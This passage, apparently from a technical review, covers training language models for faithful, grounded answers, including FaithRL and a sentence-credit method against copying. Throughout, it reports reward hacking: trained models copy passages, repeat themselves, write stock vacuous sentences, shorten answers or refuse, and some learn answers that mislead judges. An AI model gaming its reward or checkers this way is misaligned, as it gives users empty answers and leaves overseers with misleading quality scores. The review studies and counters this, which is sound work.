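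"Hacking" may be too harsh a word for the earlier version, which is more faithful than the original agent and no less accurate. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, it was more accurate than the phased version and more faithful, with 59.5% faithful reasoning compared with 35.4%. A developer whose users read the reasoning might prefer the earlier version. The researchers used their reward model for both training and evaluation, so these faithfulness scores could overstate the improvement, as RLEF's pass rate did.

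### FaithRL: HHEM scores each sentence of reasoning

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithRL, which uses HHEM-2.1 as the reward to train small models that reason at length before answering a question about a given text. In the paper's tests on news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave faithful answers 67.4% of the time, but only 6.0% of its responses had no unfaithful sentence in the reasoning. The second figure would be low even with a modest error rate per sentence, because long reasoning contains many sentences.

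Training that rewarded only correct answers made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less faithful. When the answer is right, GRPO reinforces every sentence that came before it, including the false ones, which can lead to unfaithful answers later. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions about facts that the model had got wrong on the way to a right answer, and 59% of the model's replies were unfaithful. That rate is inflated because, from every five questions, they kept only the one that caused the most errors.

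FaithRL gives all the reasoning a reward of −1 if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each sentence gets 1 if it passes HHEM's check and −1 if it fails, less any penalties for repetition. When a sentence fails HHEM's check, FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before it and has the model continue from there, so training can compare two versions with the same beginning.

The table averages five sets of questions. Qwen3-32B judged the faithfulness of the answers.

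| Model | Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | None | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| | Correct answers only | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| | FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | None | 90.1% | 69.3% |
| | Correct answers only | 81.8% | 69.9% |
| | FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7% |

Rewarding only correct answers made even Qwen3's answers less faithful. FaithRL avoided this and improved the reasoning. In the DeepSeek model's responses with correct answers, the share of unfaithful reasoning sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Qwen3-32B was again the judge, so the gain isn't limited to what HHEM can detect.

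HHEM was a better reward than Qwen3-8B, a general language model, for all three models in the study, and it took up only 13–16% of the training time. Nie and colleagues report that HHEM had 83% recall and 86% precision on 200 responses that people had labelled sentence by sentence. That recall is far above the 32% that HHEM-2.1-Open reached on RAGTruth's summaries, probably in part because a single sentence is easier to check than a whole summary.

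However, the sentence rewards don't explain most of the improvement. When the researchers kept them but removed the second attempts, the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful 67.2% of the time, barely more than before training and ten points less than with a reward for correct answers alone. HHEM seems to have been most useful for finding where the reasoning first went wrong.

Rewarding each passing sentence also gave the model a reason to repeat itself. In one example from training, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model repeatedly named the two directors and noted that this "aligns with" the source. Its reasoning included the dates 1921 and 1955 but ended without comparing them. Nearly all of these sentences could pass a groundedness check, and each pass would raise the reward.

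FaithRL discourages this by comparing each sentence with the earlier ones. If a sentence passes HHEM but nearly repeats an earlier sentence, it loses 0.2 of its reward the first time, 0.4 the second time and so on, until the fifth repetition earns nothing. A separate penalty covers repeated strings of words. Removing that penalty lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 62.3% to 54.7%, while removing the penalty for similar sentences lowered it by only about one point.

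## Copying as a way to earn the reward: the authored-sentence experiments

FaithRL's model could raise its reward by repeating itself. A model can also raise its reward by copying sentences from the source, which any checker should pass because a copied sentence is almost always supported. RLEF's summaries had already moved closer to the wording of the articles. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham and colleagues measured how much a model copies when it writes longer answers from retrieved passages, and then changed the reward to prevent it.

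### Why copying raises the reward

The ordinary reward in these experiments is the share of an answer's sentences that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scores at 0.5 or higher. To measure copying, Pham and colleagues look for runs of at least five consecutive words that also occur in the passages. A sentence counts as copied if such runs cover at least half its words. Otherwise it counts as authored, meaning the model put it in its own words.

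Suppose a share ρ of an answer's sentences is copied. If MiniCheck passes a share s_c of the copied sentences and s_a of the authored ones, the reward is

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

Whenever copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, R rises with ρ, even if the authored sentences are no more reliable than before. One of the models was Qwen3.5-9B, and one of the datasets was ASQA, whose questions call for a paragraph containing several short answers. Before training, MiniCheck failed 15.3% of the model's authored sentences on ASQA and 4.2% of its copied ones, so

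R = 0.847 + 0.111 × ρ

At these rates, an answer of four authored sentences has an expected reward of 0.847. Copying two of the four raises it to 0.903, and copying all four raises it to 0.958. Pham and colleagues found the gap in the same direction for all four models and on all four datasets where they measured it.

A more accurate checker wouldn't remove the incentive to copy. In RAGTruth's human labels, 12.2% of authored sentences contain an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones, so a checker that agreed perfectly with those labels would still reward copying by about as much as MiniCheck does. MiniCheck is right to pass the copied sentences, but they earn the reward without showing that the model can write supported sentences itself.

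### What training did to the answers

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA before and after training on this reward. A vacuous sentence is an authored sentence that MiniCheck passes even when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the model's text.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
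|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO raised the reward to 98.9% but made the answers much worse. The typical answer shrank to a short quotation, and 81% of answers had no authored sentence. Copying alone doesn't account for a reward that high, since the formula allows at most 95.8% at the original pass rates. The model also wrote far less, so fewer sentences could fail.

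Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B earned the reward in an even simpler way, by answering questions with stock sentences, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8%, but its exact match was 0.5%. It copied only 4.6% of its words, so a developer who watched only for copying would have missed the problem.

The KL penalty discourages drift from the starting model, as RLEF's second reward term does. With the penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and vacuous sentences became more common. In theory, a model trained to the optimum with this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's weight. With the weight of 0.04 that Pham and colleagues used, an answer with a reward of 1 becomes about 500 times more likely relative to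 one with a reward of 0.75. Doubling the weight cuts that factor to about 23, but training still favors the answer with the higher reward, whether it earned that reward by good writing or by copying.

The copy penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward for every copied word, just enough to cancel the advantage of copying. Copying fell to 11.8% of words, but the model then declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. A typical refusal avoids copying because it is a single sentence saying that the passages don't contain the answer. The reward stayed at 92.0%, so MiniCheck must have passed most of these refusals. Across all the models and datasets, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were unjustified, because the passages answered the question at least in part.

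Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of existing answers, also increased copying. The researchers trained it to favour the answer in each pair with more supported sentences. Even when they used only pairs whose answers copied about equally, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

### Credit for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues call their solution Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). It gives each sentence its own credit, which depends on three tests:

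1. If the sentence is copied, its credit is 0.
2. If MiniCheck passes the sentence with the question in place of the passages, the sentence is vacuous and its credit is 0.
3. If MiniCheck scores the sentence at 0.5 or lower against the passages, its credit is 0. Above 0.5, the credit rises with the score.

For a score *p* above 0.5, the credit is

credit = 1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This gives a credit of 0.26 for a score of 0.6, 0.85 for 0.9 and 1 for a perfect score. A binary credit would be 1 for all three sentences, so it would reward a claim that barely passes as much as one that MiniCheck scores at 0.9.

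ASC also makes GRPO compare sentences instead of whole answers. Because ordinary GRPO weights whole answers, a copied sentence benefits from the good sentences around it. Pham and colleagues calculated this effect in samples from the untrained models. Among sentences with nonzero weight, ordinary GRPO would reinforce 72% of the copied sentences and 59% of the vacuous ones, compared with 76% of the authored sentences that were informative and supported. ASC pools the sentences from all eight answers to a question and applies GRPO's calculation to their individual credits. A sentence that fails any test has the lowest credit in the pool, so training never reinforces it.

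### One answer scored both ways

One test question asks for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. The passage says that California doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery but does tax those from other jurisdictions, and that federal withholding applies to prizes over $5,000 at a rate that depends on the winner's tax documents. Suppose the model writes the two answers below. The MiniCheck scores are invented, and for simplicity the group has two answers instead of eight.

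| Answer | Sentence | MiniCheck score | Weight in ordinary GRPO | ASC credit | Weight in ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | California does not tax California Lottery winnings. (copied) | 0.99 | +1 | 0 | −0.86 |
| A | Lottery winnings can be taxed. (vacuous) | 0.95 | +1 | 0 | −0.86 |
| A | The state does tax prizes from lotteries elsewhere. | 0.90 | +1 | 0.85 | +1.37 |
| B | California does not tax lottery winnings. (unsupported) | 0.20 | −1 | 0 | −0.86 |
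| B | Prizes above $5,000 are subject to federal withholding. | 0.90 | −1 | 0.85 | +1.37 |
| B | The rate depends on the winner's paperwork. | 0.60 | −1 | 0.26 | −0.17 |

Under the ordinary reward, answer A scores 3/3 and answer B scores 2/3. GRPO therefore reinforces all of A, including the copied and vacuous sentences, and discourages all of B, including its two supported sentences. If the model deleted B's first sentence, B would score 2/2, so writing less would also raise the reward.

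ASC reinforces one sentence from each answer. The sentence about the winner's paperwork earns some credit, but less than the average of 0.33, so training makes it slightly less likely. With binary credit, it would get the same positive weight as the two stronger sentences.

Qwen3.5-4B wrote the first sentence of B before training. The sentence is wrong because it omits the restriction to California's own lottery. Copying the passage would have avoided the error, which is why the ordinary reward favours copying.

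### Results on four models and five datasets

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on ASQA and the questions in RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two datasets and three others not used in training, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model that had no part in training, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence.

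In all 20 combinations, ASC lowered the share of authored sentences that were unsupported, by a median of 38%, and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer, by a median of 46%. The second result matters because a model can lower its error rate just by writing fewer risky sentences. The table gives averages over the five datasets for two of the models. The "sentence reward" compares sentences as ASC does but gives 1 to every sentence that MiniCheck passes, even if it is copied or vacuous.

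| Model | Training | Authored sentences that are unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 4.9% |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 23.3% |
| | Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 79.7% |
| | Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 11.8% |
| | ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.9% | 1.1 | 38% | 4.7% |
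| | GRPO with KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.1 | 41% | 4.0% |
| | Copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.4 | 16% | 7.0% |
| | Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.0 | 43% | 4.0% |
| | ASC | 10.9% | 1.6 | 25% | 0.7% |

The copy penalty gives Qwen by far its lowest error rate, but only because the model refuses four questions in five. The sentence reward gives Llama a slightly lower error rate than ASC does, but the model copies more than it did before training and writes a third fewer supported sentences of its own than with ASC.

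Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one. For each of 250 questions, they labelled one authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version. The passages didn't support 33.2% of the original model's sentences and 24.8% of the ASC model's, a 25% reduction. For the same model and dataset, Gemma classified 27.9% and 17.4% as unsupported, a 38% reduction. Gemma's rates are lower partly because Pham and colleagues set its threshold to count a sentence as an error only when Gemma rejects it with near certainty.

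The gain in support didn't make the answers noticeably better or worse overall. Two LLM judges rated the ASC answers about as good as the original models' answers and better than those from every other method. Human annotators preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and the rest were ties. The difference between 22 and 12 could be due to chance.

Qwen3.5-9B's error rate was 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher with binary credit than with graded credit on all five datasets, while copying and vacuous sentences stayed about the same. These differences are small, and two training runs with graded credit differed by up to 1.1 points. But both graded runs had a lower error rate on every dataset than the average of the three binary runs, so graded credit probably helps.

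In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the binary reward did better than the graded one, but the graded reward scored whole answers, which a model could pad. In ASC, the grade reflects MiniCheck's confidence in one sentence, and a safe sentence can't make up for a bad one.

### Remaining weaknesses

ASC discourages justified refusals as well as evasive ones. Before training, about 85% of the questions the models refused had no answer in the passages. After ASC training, the models answer most of those questions anyway. In 181 such cases, the LLM judge mostly preferred the original refusal, giving ASC a win rate of 32%. A developer whose search component often returns the wrong passages would need a separate reward for declining to answer.

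The copy test matches words, so changing every fifth word of a source sentence evades it. MiniCheck also gives the model a reason to stay close to the source, because it passed 91% of the authored sentences that most resembled a passage sentence and 75% of those that resembled one least. The models didn't exploit this in the experiments, and ASC produced fewer close paraphrases than the original model in 17 of the 20 combinations. Larger models or longer training might give a different result, since the experiments stopped at 9 billion parameters and one pass through 3,689 questions.

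The credit also inherits MiniCheck's mistakes. On human-labelled responses from RAGTruth, its balanced accuracy was 75%.

### When copying is the aim

Some developers want models to copy more. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) train models to build their answers from the source's own words. They argue that a quotation is its own evidence, because the reader can find it in the source, and that rewording can introduce errors. Their main concern is medicine, where a doctor who has never treated a rare disease may not notice that a paraphrase has changed the meaning of a guideline.

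Long and colleagues trained three models with DPO, using only 365 questions with passages. On FaithEval, where the passages contradict what a model is likely to have learned, the trained models gave the passage's answer 89–93% of the time, 12 to 25 percentage points more often than the best competing method. Copying automatically raises a groundedness checker's score, but it raises the FaithEval score only if the model reaches the right answer. Part of the gain may come from learning which answer to choose rather than from copying, because the preferred training examples ended with the correct answer and some of the rejected ones ended with a wrong answer. Long and colleagues also warn that a model trained this way will reproduce errors in its source word for word.

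Pham and colleagues suggest that the ordinary reward already provides the quotations some applications need, but their results make that doubtful. After training with plain GRPO, Qwen habitually quoted 14 words that often left out the answer, and Llama learned to write "A film was made." A developer who wants useful quotations would have to reward relevance as well.

Choosing what to quote is hard even for a system that can only quote. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers with passages taken word for word from them. Every answer is supported, so a groundedness check wouldn't measure its quality. On 100 query-passage pairs where people had marked the most relevant text, the best model's selections had a word-level F1 of only 53.6% against theirs.

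*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) rewards a model for using words from the passages that contain the key evidence and penalises it for copying from irrelevant ones. The method needs no checker, but someone has to label the key passages in the training data first.

### Judging with a checker not used in training

A model's training reward is poor evidence that its answers have improved. Averaged over the 20 combinations, GRPO with the KL penalty had a higher reward than ASC (92.7% against 90.6%), but both LLM judges preferred ASC's answers. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the models that check robots' behaviour, recommends scoring the results with the checker used in training and again with several not used in training. If the model has only learned to exploit the first checker's mistakes, its scores from the other checkers should be much lower.

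Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of points. A panel of three stronger models checked the same answers but took no part in training. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the points that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. By the end, they rejected 65%. The score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, while the score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When a stronger model checked the answers during training, the panel rejected 15–21% of the new credits throughout.

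A held-out checker reveals mistakes specific to the training checker, but it won't reveal copying, because copied sentences are supported. Pham and colleagues kept MiniCheck-FT5 out of training. After plain GRPO, it passed 96.1% of Qwen's authored sentences on ASQA, up from 82.5%. That result alone would make the training look successful, but few answers still had an authored sentence to check. MiniCheck-FT5 is also closely related to the training checker, but an unrelated checker would pass copied sentences too.

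Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar limit, even when they trained with the stronger checker. Panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of the medical questions when they used the list of points, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The list mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model had become long-winded and less accurate. A developer therefore needs to measure what the reward leaves out. In the ASQA experiment, the warning signs were answer length, the share of copied words, refusals and exact match, which can all be measured without another groundedness classifier.

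Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a model trained against one LLM judge can learn answers that also mislead judges not used in its training. People should therefore check some of the answers too, though the sample need not be large. The human comparison of ASC with the original Llama model used 500 sentences, which was enough to show that the drop in unsupported sentences was unlikely to be due to chance.
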